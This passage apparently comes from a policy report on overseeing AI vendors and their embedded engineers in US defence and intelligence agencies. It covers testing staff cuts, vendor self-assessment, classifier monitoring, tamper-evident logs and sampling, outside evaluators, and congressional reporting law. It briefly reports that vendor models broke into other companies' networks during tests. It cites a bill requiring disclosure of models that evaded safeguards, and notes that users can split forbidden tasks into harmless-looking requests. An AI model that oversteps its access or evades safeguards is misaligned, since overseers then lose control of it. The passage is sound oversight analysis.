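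Some posts have since returned. GAO's breakdown of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The group that assesses cyber security fell from 10 posts to 5, then recovered to 9. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the same GAO report, gives a higher starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

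The department has also stopped publishing the office's findings, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

These cuts may not directly affect an embedded team, because the office might never have tested the team's model. The office concentrates on large weapons programmes, and in February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. It is probably even less likely to oversee a model that an agency rents as a service. But the cuts removed experienced testers whom another part of the department could have borrowed.

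The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has a more direct role in testing AI. Its job includes rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. But Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that February, or 126 for each member of the division's staff. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

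### Vendors as judges of their own risks

With so few government testers, an agency may simply accept the vendor's assessment. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI cite the companies' knowledge as a reason to rely on them. According to the text quoted by The Intercept, the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of coming developments, which would help the Pentagon avoid surprises.

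This is partly right, because a vendor sees its model fail for thousands of customers and knows what its next model can do months before an agency gets it. A government tester without that knowledge could take weeks to find a fault that the vendor's staff could have described in an email.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the companies' forecasts offer little evidence and stress risks that suit their interests, such as an AI arms race. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and she questions whether such companies are fit to help design safeguards. She calls letting them settle questions of life and death a "subversion of democratic processes" and wants independent assessment.

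The break-ins are ambiguous evidence, because the companies failed to contain their models during tests but disclosed the failures to the public themselves. Khlaaf's point about incentives is stronger, since even a competent and honest vendor has little reason to search hard for a fault that might end its contract.

An agency can use the vendor's knowledge by requiring a list of known failures with each new version and asking the vendor to propose tests, as long as somebody else chooses the final test cases and decides whether the model passes.

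### The vendor as a check on the agency

Some vendors also offer to monitor the customer, as OpenAI does with its classifiers and cleared staff. Classifiers can examine every request as it arrives, which no inspector could do, and block a forbidden use before any harm occurs. They work best when the problem is clear from the wording of the request.

Many limits on security agencies depend on facts that are not in the request. "List every place this phone visited in March" could be a lawful question about a foreign officer or the forbidden tracking of an American. A classifier that has no information about whose phone it is must either block both requests or allow both. A user can also split a forbidden task into several harmless-looking requests.

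Embedded staff may know context that a classifier lacks, but they cannot read every request, and their employer wants to keep the customer. OpenAI writes that its safety researchers will "help improve systems over time". That is useful, but it does not give them the power to stop a particular use. The engineers are also poorly placed to check changes they made themselves.

OpenAI's statement includes no figures for flagged requests, blocked requests or interventions by staff. An inspector general could produce such figures by planting test requests. The inspector's team would mix 100 forbidden requests and 100 similar but legitimate ones into ordinary work, using invented data and without warning the vendor's staff on site. It would then count how many forbidden requests the classifiers flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many reached someone with authority to act. If the classifiers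 flagged 80 but staff read five or fewer, the main failure would be in human review. The legitimate requests would show how often the safeguards obstructed lawful work.

### What each side can see

How much a vendor can see of a classified deployment depends on who runs the system. Anthropic, which only supplied its model to the Pentagon, could not see the department's prompts. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI can see more because it operates the classifiers, but it has not said whether its staff can read the requests or only the classifiers' scores.

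The agency can see its own prompts and the model's answers if it keeps them. It usually cannot examine the training data, the model's parameters or how the vendor's classifiers work. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked vendors to fill in worksheets about how they tested and protected their systems. In its own review a year later, the unit found that contractors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The unit concluded that the Defense Department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

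A more recent GAO survey suggests that this has not changed much. GAO asked 10 parts of the department, including Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force complained that companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that the survey is too small to represent the whole department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025.

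An agency can do most of its testing by observing how the model behaves, without the vendor's trade secrets. But it needs the right to test the exact version in use, notice of every change, and the classifier scores and thresholds for its own requests.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A company can work closely with a military and still know little about the activities it is supporting. Microsoft sold software, cloud storage, AI services and engineering support to Israel's defence ministry during the war in Gaza. In January 2025, the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the ministry had bought about 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy.

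Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had interviewed employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

In August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review and brought in an outside law firm. Its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's services.

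Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the second review did not open the ministry's files. It relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Microsoft already had those records in May, but by the second review journalists had told it what to look for.

The May statement may have been accurate, but it was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. An inspector should also treat an AI vendor's assurance that it has seen no misuse as weak evidence, and ask what the vendor could have seen. The case also suggests that vendors that cannot read a customer's data could still be required to ask the agency to explain a sudden rise in translation or audio storage, since they can often see the amount of use, its location and the services involved.

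The comparison has limits. Microsoft was supplying a foreign government, largely through a commercial cloud. Embedded AI engineers in American agencies have clearances and may see the mission itself, so they could notice more than Microsoft's reviewers did, but they could lawfully tell fewer people.

### The record of one decision

Suppose an analyst at the invented agency reports that a phone number belongs to a militia commander. Three weeks later the agency learns that it belongs to a doctor. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs seven items:

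| Item | What to keep | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with any further training | Vendor, and the agency if it hosts the model |
| Standing instructions | The full text in force, and who last changed it | Both |
| Safeguard settings | Thresholds, classifier version and the scores for this request | Whoever runs the safety stack |
| Tools | What the model could use, what it did use and what data came back | Agency |
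| Person ordering | The individual account, the exact request and the authority for it | Agency |
| Output | The whole answer, including any warnings or earlier refusals | Agency, and the vendor if it runs the service |
| Human action | What the analyst did next, when, and what else they checked | Agency, often in a separate system |

Each item in the record lets an investigator rule out some explanations. If the database returned the wrong owner, the model may have reported the result accurately. If the model attached a warning and the analyst deleted it, the problem lies with the analyst or the office's procedures. If, a day earlier, an engineer had removed an instruction to check a second source, the investigator has to find out who approved the change.

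The items also need a shared reference number and accurate times. Without them, an investigator who has the agency's list of requests and the vendor's list of settings may be unable to tell which settings applied to which request.

The model's answer needs to be saved because running the request again may not reproduce it. Models often generate text partly at random, and the database may have changed. Asking the model to explain its earlier answer is also unreliable, because the explanation may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached that answer. An analyst who relies on an engineer's spoken advice should add a brief note of it to the file.

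The agency should hold the master copy of the log, including any classifier scores from the vendor's system, which the vendor should send as they are produced. Nobody whose work appears in the log should be able to alter it, including the engineers, who may have administrator accounts, and the mission manager, whose orders are in it.

The log can expose tampering if each entry includes a short code that the system calculates from the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An administrator with full control could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest code to the inspector general's office, where the administrator cannot reach it. Corrections should be new entries that leave the originals in place.

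A complete log is valuable to a spy because it shows what the agency is looking for. It may also contain information about Americans that the agency must delete after a set time. The agency can store the contents of intercepts separately, limit who may read them and agree deletion dates with its lawyers. It should suspend deletion when an investigation begins.

### How many log entries to review

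Nobody can read every entry in a busy system, so reviewers often take a random sample. If a share *p* of the actions is out of bounds, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that one action is within bounds, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* actions in the sample are. If one action in 10,000 is out of bounds, a review of 1,000 actions has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, of finding at least one.

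To find the sample needed for a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For one in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 actions. At two minutes each, the review would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample and that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, they need to review about 60,000 actions.

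Finding no violations in a sample does not mean the whole log has none. If reviewers check 1,000 actions and find no violations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. A log of 100,000 actions could still contain nearly 300 violations.

Reviewers can find violations much more reliably by concentrating on the actions most likely to be out of bounds. They might pick out runs that began at night, requests that succeeded after an earlier refusal, actions from engineers' accounts, and anything that happened soon after a threshold changed. Suppose a log of 100,000 actions contains 10 violations, and these rules select 2,000 actions that include eight of them. Reviewers who check 1,000 of the selected actions at random have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one violation, compared with about 10% if they draw the 1,000 from the whole log.

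That result depends on good rules for selecting which actions to review. If the rules select only activity at night, reviewers will miss misconduct during the day, and the vendor's staff can avoid rules they know about. The agency should choose the rules itself, change them from time to time and review some actions at random to find problems it did not expect. If reviewers used 800 of their 1,000 checks on the selected actions and 200 on a random sample of the rest of the log, they would still have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the eight.

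For the most serious actions, someone should review every run instead of a sample. If the agency starts 40 runs a month against live foreign systems, someone should read all 40 from beginning to end, because a step that looks harmless alone may be unacceptable in context.

### Whether outside evaluators can reach classified work

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators examine their work much more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. The update also specified that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

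METR's first reports from this work suggest that such evaluators can disagree with their host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

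OpenAI followed in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

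None of these companies can extend its evaluators' access to a classified network on its own, because the agency decides who may enter. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. In a deployment where the company cannot see the prompts, evaluators would learn very little by matching the company's understanding.

They could still examine the work done at the company. They could test the model before the agency customises it, and check how the company approves changes and what it tells agencies about known faults. They could also apply the same customisation method to unclassified data and test the result. This would reveal some problems with the method but might miss those that come from the agency's own data.

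An outside evaluator could test the classified version only if the agency appointed them, sponsored their clearances and provided a secure place to work. The evaluator could not publish the results, so the agreement should let them report directly to the inspector general, without the vendor or the mission manager editing the findings. An evaluator who also works inside the vendor has useful knowledge but depends on the vendor's goodwill for access. The agency should either choose someone else or require the evaluator to disclose the relationship.

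The auditors hired under the accord could help sooner if their work covers models that the company customises for agencies. A contracting officer can ask the vendor for the auditors' terms of engagement. If the terms leave out these models, the officer can make adding them a condition of the next renewal.

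## Informing Congress

Outside evaluators can examine classified work only if an agency lets them, whereas several laws require the executive branch to tell congressional committees about secret activities. But these laws concern operations and programmes, and contain very little about the people who carry them out. A committee can therefore learn that an agency broke into a foreign network without learning that a company's engineer helped.

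### Reports to the intelligence committees

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, in section 3091 of title 50, make the President responsible for keeping the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and what the government is doing to correct it. An agency can start an activity without the committees' approval.

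Section 3092 gives a similar duty to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains how agencies carry out this duty under Intelligence Community Directive 112. Agencies should report, among other things, activities likely to have a major effect on foreign policy and new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. Each agency decides which of its own activities qualify.

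The agency then generally has 14 days to notify the committees in writing. The period starts when the agency makes a "final determination" that it should report the activity, so it can take six months to decide without missing the deadline. The first use of an AI model to break into foreign networks could well count as a new collection technique, but adding six engineers to a team that already uses the model probably would not.

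Some of the most sensitive work takes place in controlled access programmes, which limit knowledge of an activity to a small group. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and congressional leaders before it creates one. For programmes created since 23 December 2024, the agency also may not spend money from the main intelligence budget until it has given this notice. If an agency puts its embedded team inside such a programme, these committees should at least know that the programme exists.

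Section 3092 covers activities "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency, so an agency can't leave an activity unreported just because a company did the work. But a written report need only give the relevant facts and explain why they matter. An official who regards the company's engineers as ordinary technical support could leave them out in good faith.

The committees can fill this gap by requesting information, because an agency must give them any material on intelligence activities that they request for their work, including the legal basis for an activity. This duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives an agency room to delay or limit its answer. However, under section 3091, nothing in the law authorises withholding information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

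The Congressional Research Service describes a practice of briefing only the two senior members of each intelligence committee on especially sensitive activities. No statute provides for this, but the committees have accepted it. A staffer whose own member knows nothing about embedded engineers should therefore find out whether the committee's chair does.

### Covert action and the clause on third parties

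A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the American role becoming apparent. The definition excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Using a model to copy files from a foreign ministry would therefore normally be intelligence collection, while using it to shut down the ministry's computers and hide who did it could be covert action.

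The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to approve each covert action in a written finding. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours of the decision. The President ordinarily reports the finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit the report to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. If the President gives no prior notice, he or she must give the committees a full account "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

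The finding must name every government agency that will take a significant part and specify whether the President expects to use a third party that is not "a contractor or contract agent of" the government. This clause appears not to cover a vendor with a government contract, so a finding could omit the company even if its engineers play a central part in the authorised operation.

The exemption's history helps explain it. Congress passed the clause in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials used foreign money and private go-betweens to arm rebels in Nicaragua. The danger then was that people not bound by the government's rules would carry out its policy. Contractors are supposed to be bound by those rules. If an agency other than the CIA directs a contractor to take part in a covert action "in any way", the contractor must be subject to CIA regulations or the agency's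 own written policies. An agency that used its embedded engineers in a covert action should therefore have such a policy, and the committees can ask to see it.

The section doesn't define "contractor", and two kinds of arrangement are harder to classify. When an integrator supplies a model, the model's developer may have no contract with the government for that use, so the developer's engineers could arguably be third parties. A company working under an other transaction agreement might also not be a contractor in the usual procurement sense. The government would probably reply that the word has its ordinary meaning and covers anyone who works for the government under an agreement, directly or through another company.

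Even where the clause applies, it achieves little. It requires the finding to specify "whether" the President expects to use a third party, so the finding could say yes without naming the company. The President must later report significant changes to a covert action, but the factors the law lists for deciding what is significant, such as the risk to life, the cost and possible damage to diplomatic relations, don't include handing part of the work to a company.

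### Military cyber operations

The armed forces report mainly to the four congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. Under section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must notify them in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. An operation qualifies if:

- the armed forces carry it out
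- its purpose is to cause a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation, or on a country with which American forces are not openly fighting
- officials rate one of several risks as medium or high, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or the secretary considers the operation important enough to report.

Covert actions are exempt because they have their own reporting rules. So are training exercises to which every affected country consents.

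If a company's engineer operates the model, it could be unclear whether the operation meets the requirement that the armed forces carry it out. The sensible reading is that an operation under military command remains a military operation, regardless of who operates the model. The text does not settle this, so a committee should get the department's interpretation in writing. It can easily ask, because the secretary must send the committees the department's procedures for these notices and tell them 14 days before changing them.

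Section 396 requires the department to notify Congress within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, and to send a quarterly summary of legal reviews of such capabilities. It is unclear how this applies to a customised AI model. If the department treats the model itself as a weapon, lawyers must review it and the department must notify Congress of each use. If the department treats the model as a tool that writes weapons, it may need to review only the attack code, and lawyers might never review a change to the model's training.

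| What Congress must hear about | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Must the report mention contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant intelligence activities and failures | Director of National Intelligence and agency heads | Intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of deciding to report | No |
| Illegal intelligence activities | President | Intelligence committees | Promptly | No |
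| A new controlled access programme | Agency head | Intelligence and appropriations committees, congressional leaders | Before creating it | No |
| Covert action | President | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | Only whether it will use third parties other than government contractors |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence secretary | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | No |
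| Use of a cyber weapon | Defence secretary | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | No |
| All offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations | Senior defence officials | Defence committees | Every quarter | No |

### How an operation can fall between committees

Intelligence agencies act mainly under title 50 and the armed forces under title 10, and different committees oversee each. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Department of Defense, and it has long shared its chief with US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations.

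Suppose that in March the invented signals-intelligence agency uses its customised model to enter a foreign telephone network and copy call records. This is intelligence collection, and the agency considers it too routine for a separate report. In May a military command asks the agency to keep the access open in case of war. In July the command uses that access to shut down the network for an hour, and the defence secretary notifies the defence committees the next day.

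The intelligence committees may know that the agency collects from foreign telephone networks but not that the military shut one down. The defence committees know about the shutdown, though perhaps not about the months of access that made it possible. The vendor's operations engineer may have steered the model during both the collection and the shutdown, but none of the reports to the committees has to mention the engineer.

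The armed forces can describe the work in May as "operational preparation of the environment", steps that make a later mission possible. The Pentagon counts this as traditional military activity, which needs no finding. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2009 House report that accused the Pentagon of applying the label where there was "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". According to the House report, such activities often escaped the intelligence committees' scrutiny, and the defence committees could not be expected to oversee work outside their jurisdiction.

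In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities, which made that label easier to use in cyberspace. Its negotiators argued that the executive branch had wasted years debating whether such operations were covert actions, and saw no reason to restrict secrecy in cyberspace more than on land or at sea. The argument is reasonable for an operation that supports an ordinary military campaign. But as a result, the intelligence committees, which have the most experience with secret technical collection, have no automatic right to notice of these operations. The defence committees get quarterly briefings instead.

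An agency that supplies the tools may be unsure whether it has to report anything. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), a law journal article on section 395, describes a hypothetical lawyer at an agency that supported a military cyber operation. A staffer on an intelligence committee emails to accuse the agency of breaking the law by failing to notify the committee. The lawyer then has to start working out whether an exception applies, which would have been better done earlier.

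Overlapping membership reduces the problem. Under the rules that created the intelligence committees, some of their members also sit on the defence committees. But a member who hears about the access in one committee and the shutdown in another may not realise that both concern the same operation. Agencies could help, with very little effort, by putting the same reference number on every report about an operation, whichever committee receives it.

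### Counting the contractors

Congress also gets information about contractors through the intelligence budget. Each year the Director of National Intelligence sends the intelligence committees a personnel assessment for every intelligence agency. Under section 3098 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the assessment must estimate the number and cost of core contract personnel, but it must describe the work only of those who collect or analyse intelligence. An engineer who customises a model probably does neither, and would be counted in the total without a description of their work. If the agency classifies the engineer as product support, they would not be counted at all.

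The figures come from an annual inventory, which the intelligence community began because Congress was concerned that agencies relied too heavily on contractors and could not count them. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) examined the inventory at eight civilian agencies and offices, including the CIA and the FBI. It did not cover the NSA or the other military intelligence agencies, although the inventory does. The auditors compared 287 records from 2010 and 2011 with the underlying contracts and found:

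- For 37% of the records, the agency could not document how many contractors it had reported.
- For 40%, it had no evidence for its stated reason for using contractors, such as a need for unique expertise.
- In about a fifth, the reported cost was wrong by more than 10%.

GAO's sample was random, but some records were too sensitive to include, so these percentages do not describe the agencies' contracts as a whole.

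Agencies also counted contractors in different ways. One agency reported 16 full-time workers on a contract, based on the hours the company had billed. Another agency's method, based on the hours expected when the contract was signed, would have given 27. The reported number of core contractors fell by nearly a third between 2009 and 2011, but GAO found that a "significant portion" of the decline came from new definitions and better data systems. One agency had stopped counting its information technology help desk. The office that compiled the figures did not fully explain these changes when it reported the decline to Congress.

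A decision like the one about the help desk could remove AI engineers from the count. If an agency moved 20 of them from "core contract personnel" to "technical support", its inventory would show less reliance on contractors even though the same people did the same work.

Some of this improved later. GAO reports that from fiscal year 2014 agencies had to list up to three functions for each contract and identify work that was critical or that closely supported inherently governmental functions. In August 2015 the intelligence community revised Directive 612, its rule on core contract personnel, to require an annual accuracy review of at least two agencies' figures. The revision also removed the directive's workforce planning provisions, even though GAO had asked for stronger ones. In 2019 the Department of Justice issued guidance on supervising work that closely supports inherently governmental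 functions, but GAO closed similar recommendations to the CIA, the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as not implemented.

Counting personnel was apparently still a problem in May 2017, when a law gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report to the intelligence committees on the method for counting civilian employees and contractors, according to the U.S. Code. The law also ended externally imposed limits on the number of intelligence personnel starting in October 2018, which should have removed one reason to use contractors instead of employees.

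These changes let a committee with questions about AI staff ask whether an agency marked its AI contract in the inventory as critical or closely associated work. An agency that marked it as neither should have to explain why, since customising a model will often be both.

### Whether AI makes secrecy harder to oversee

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI worsens problems that secrecy already causes. The public relies on what she calls "secrecy surrogates", such as congressional committees, courts and government lawyers, to examine activities it cannot see. The Miller Center's excerpt, *Losing public law values*, explains why AI makes each surrogate's job harder.

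She argues in part that power inside an agency moves toward engineers. Government lawyers can question an official about the reasons for a decision, but may be unable to learn what an algorithm considered or what data a contractor used to train it. Engineers, who often have no training in law or policy, make choices that build values into the system.

She also describes a "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it difficult to discover which agency caused an error, and AI adds uncertainty about which of the people who built, trained and used the system is responsible. Involving private companies adds more people who could be responsible. She writes that even when congressional committees gain access to secret programmes, they have had "persistent challenges" in understanding complicated technology.

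Simpler cases offer some support for this. Deeks notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that oversees them. Senator Mark Warner's disputed account of Mythos and the NSA's classified systems may be a more recent example.

Congressional committees have more power than the public debate suggests. They can demand documents in closed session, call officials back when an answer is unclear, and control funding. Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may spend money on an activity only if Congress has specifically authorised the money for that activity or a narrow exception applies, and it may not spend anything on an activity Congress has refused to fund. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that the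 bill's classified spending schedule has the force of law. Any senator may read the schedule under the committee's rules. A committee could use a classified condition to withhold money for an embedded team until the agency named the team's supervisors, without revealing the team to anyone else.

A committee has to know about an arrangement before it can attach a condition to it. The pay of six engineers may be a small part of a large computing contract, and the budget request does not have to list it separately. Committees may also be unwilling to use their power. Laura Dickinson, a professor at George Washington University, cites an article by Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr for the point that Congress and the President are often "enthusiastic partners" in expanding presidential power. In *Privatization and the National Security Constitution* (2026), she adds that contracting out makes the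 imbalance worse, because the laws that limit the executive mostly assume that government employees do the work.

Committees also depend on people who volunteer information. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) describe career civil servants as an early warning system for Congress, and note that a civil servant's disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to President Trump's first impeachment. If an agency replaces civil servants with a model and a vendor's engineers, Congress loses possible informants. The engineers also have lawful channels for disclosure, but their legal protection has more gaps and their employer wants to keep the contract.

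Deeks is more persuasive about the models than about the staff. A committee may struggle to judge whether a new set of training data is safe, and an agency may be unable to explain it. But a committee needs no technical knowledge to ask how many company employees have accounts on a system, who gives them orders and whether any of them started an operation. Embedding company staff may also help with one of Deeks's proposals, that lawyers and military operators should work closely with the engineers who build and test these systems. An engineer on site is easier to question than one at the company's headquarters, provided that the agency sends its lawyers to do so.

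### What Congress has done so far

Senator Elizabeth Warren did not ask directly about embedded staff in her July letter to the defence secretary, but she requested the complete contracts, which would reveal any clauses on them. The intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session, so they may have examined a subject even if there is no public letter or hearing on it.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, comes closer to the subject. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Pentagon, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose:

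- their security practices, and who has access to a model's parameters and training
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions
- national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour, within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

The companies would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

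The bill's reports could reveal some embedded staff, because an engineer who customises a model for a command may have access to the model's training. But the bill is mainly meant to protect the military from spies if a company's security fails, so those reports would not necessarily reveal that a commander had asked an engineer to do something improper. The reports would go to the Pentagon, and Congress would still have to ask for them.

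The annual intelligence bills are another possible vehicle. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the full Senate on 20 May. The House committee passed its version on 20 July, and its chairman, Rick Crawford, said that rigorous oversight was a "heightened responsibility" because intelligence work is hidden from the public (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new authorities.

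ExecutiveGov reports that the House bill would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations. More access will probably mean more embedded engineers, so a committee that approves the money has a good opportunity to require a count of them. Part of each bill may be classified, so a staffer should check the classified annex as well as the public text before concluding that a bill does not cover these engineers.

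By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add strong limits to the final act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the bill that would provide the money, was still a draft on 15 November. Officials would need to check what has since become law.

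The 2026 defence act shows that Congress can legislate on AI in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the act has a subtitle on the subject. The act also loosened the rules on company staff by exempting talent-exchange participants from the limits on contacting their old office.

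Goodwin and Salem want Congress to go further and bar contractors from supplying AI with capabilities for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it does not use AI for either purpose. They cite as precedent a section of the fiscal year 2019 defence authorisation act that restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. Such a ban would settle some disputes about what a model may do, but identifying who inside an agency may change the model would still require a separate reporting rule.

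### What a lawsuit made public

The public learned of the clause on embedded OpenAI engineers from the 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, said this appeared to be the first time explicit terms had shown the extent of the AI companies' collaboration with the Pentagon.

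The intelligence and defence committees may have seen the same clause in private, but their members might not have been free to tell anyone. A lawsuit reveals less than a classified briefing, but outsiders can read and challenge what it reveals. Khlaaf's objection to companies assessing their own risks, for example, rests on contract language that she could quote.

Freedom of Information Act requests have clear limits. The government blacked out new deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and also blacked out OpenAI's "System Oversight" section. The Act does not apply to contractors, as Deeks points out, so requesters cannot get a company's own records of what its engineers did unless the government has a copy. A request about the NSA's engineers would probably produce even less, since the agency would not confirm that those engineers exist.

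A requester also cannot be sure of getting the right document. When OpenAI and the Pentagon disowned the contract version that asked for "minimal refusal rates", a Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of the mistake and then stopped responding. A congressional committee can insist on an answer and ask for the signed version and every draft. Corporate confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold a passage from members who already handle classified budgets.

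### Questions for a committee

If a committee asks a general question about embedded staff, the agency can truthfully reply that a vendor provides technical support under government supervision, and the committee will learn almost nothing. The committee should ask for a particular document with each question, because whether that document exists has a yes-or-no answer.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
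|---|---|
| Which agreement brings the engineers into the agency, and who may give them orders? | The signed agreement and all amendments, without redactions |
| How many are there, and how does the agency count them? | Its latest entry in the inventory of core contract personnel, or the memo that classifies them as product support |
| What may they do? | The statement of work, and the written determination that none of it is inherently governmental |
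| What does the system let them do? | A list of every account that vendor staff hold, with its permissions |
| Has any of them started or steered an operation against a live foreign system? | The log of runs from those accounts, with the order that approved each run |
| Under which legal authority did each operation take place, and which committee heard about it? | The approval for the operation, and the agency's record of notices to Congress |
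| Did any of them take part in a covert action? | The finding, and the agency's written policy on contractors who participate |
| Have lawyers reviewed the model, or the tools it produces, as weapons? | The legal review |
| What has gone wrong? | Incident notices between the vendor and the agency, and any inspector general's report |
| Could the agency continue without the engineers? | The results of its latest test without them |

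The intelligence committees should ask the questions about intelligence operations and findings, since they have the clearest right to the answers. The armed services committees can ask the remaining questions about any arrangement in the Department of Defense. For the NSA, both sets of committees should send the same questions and compare the replies.

If a committee has time for only one request, the list of accounts is the best choice. An agency can produce it in a day, it does not depend on how a lawyer classifies the work, and a member with no technical training can use it to see whether a company employee can start an operation. If the agency has no such list, that is itself a serious problem.

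## Establishing who answers for harm

A list of accounts can show that a company employee was able to start an operation, but not who must answer for it if someone is injured. A prosecutor has to prove what a person knew or intended, while a victim who sues has to find a defendant without immunity. A hypothetical incident at the same signals-intelligence agency illustrates how far prosecution and a lawsuit can each establish responsibility.

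### A hospital loses its network

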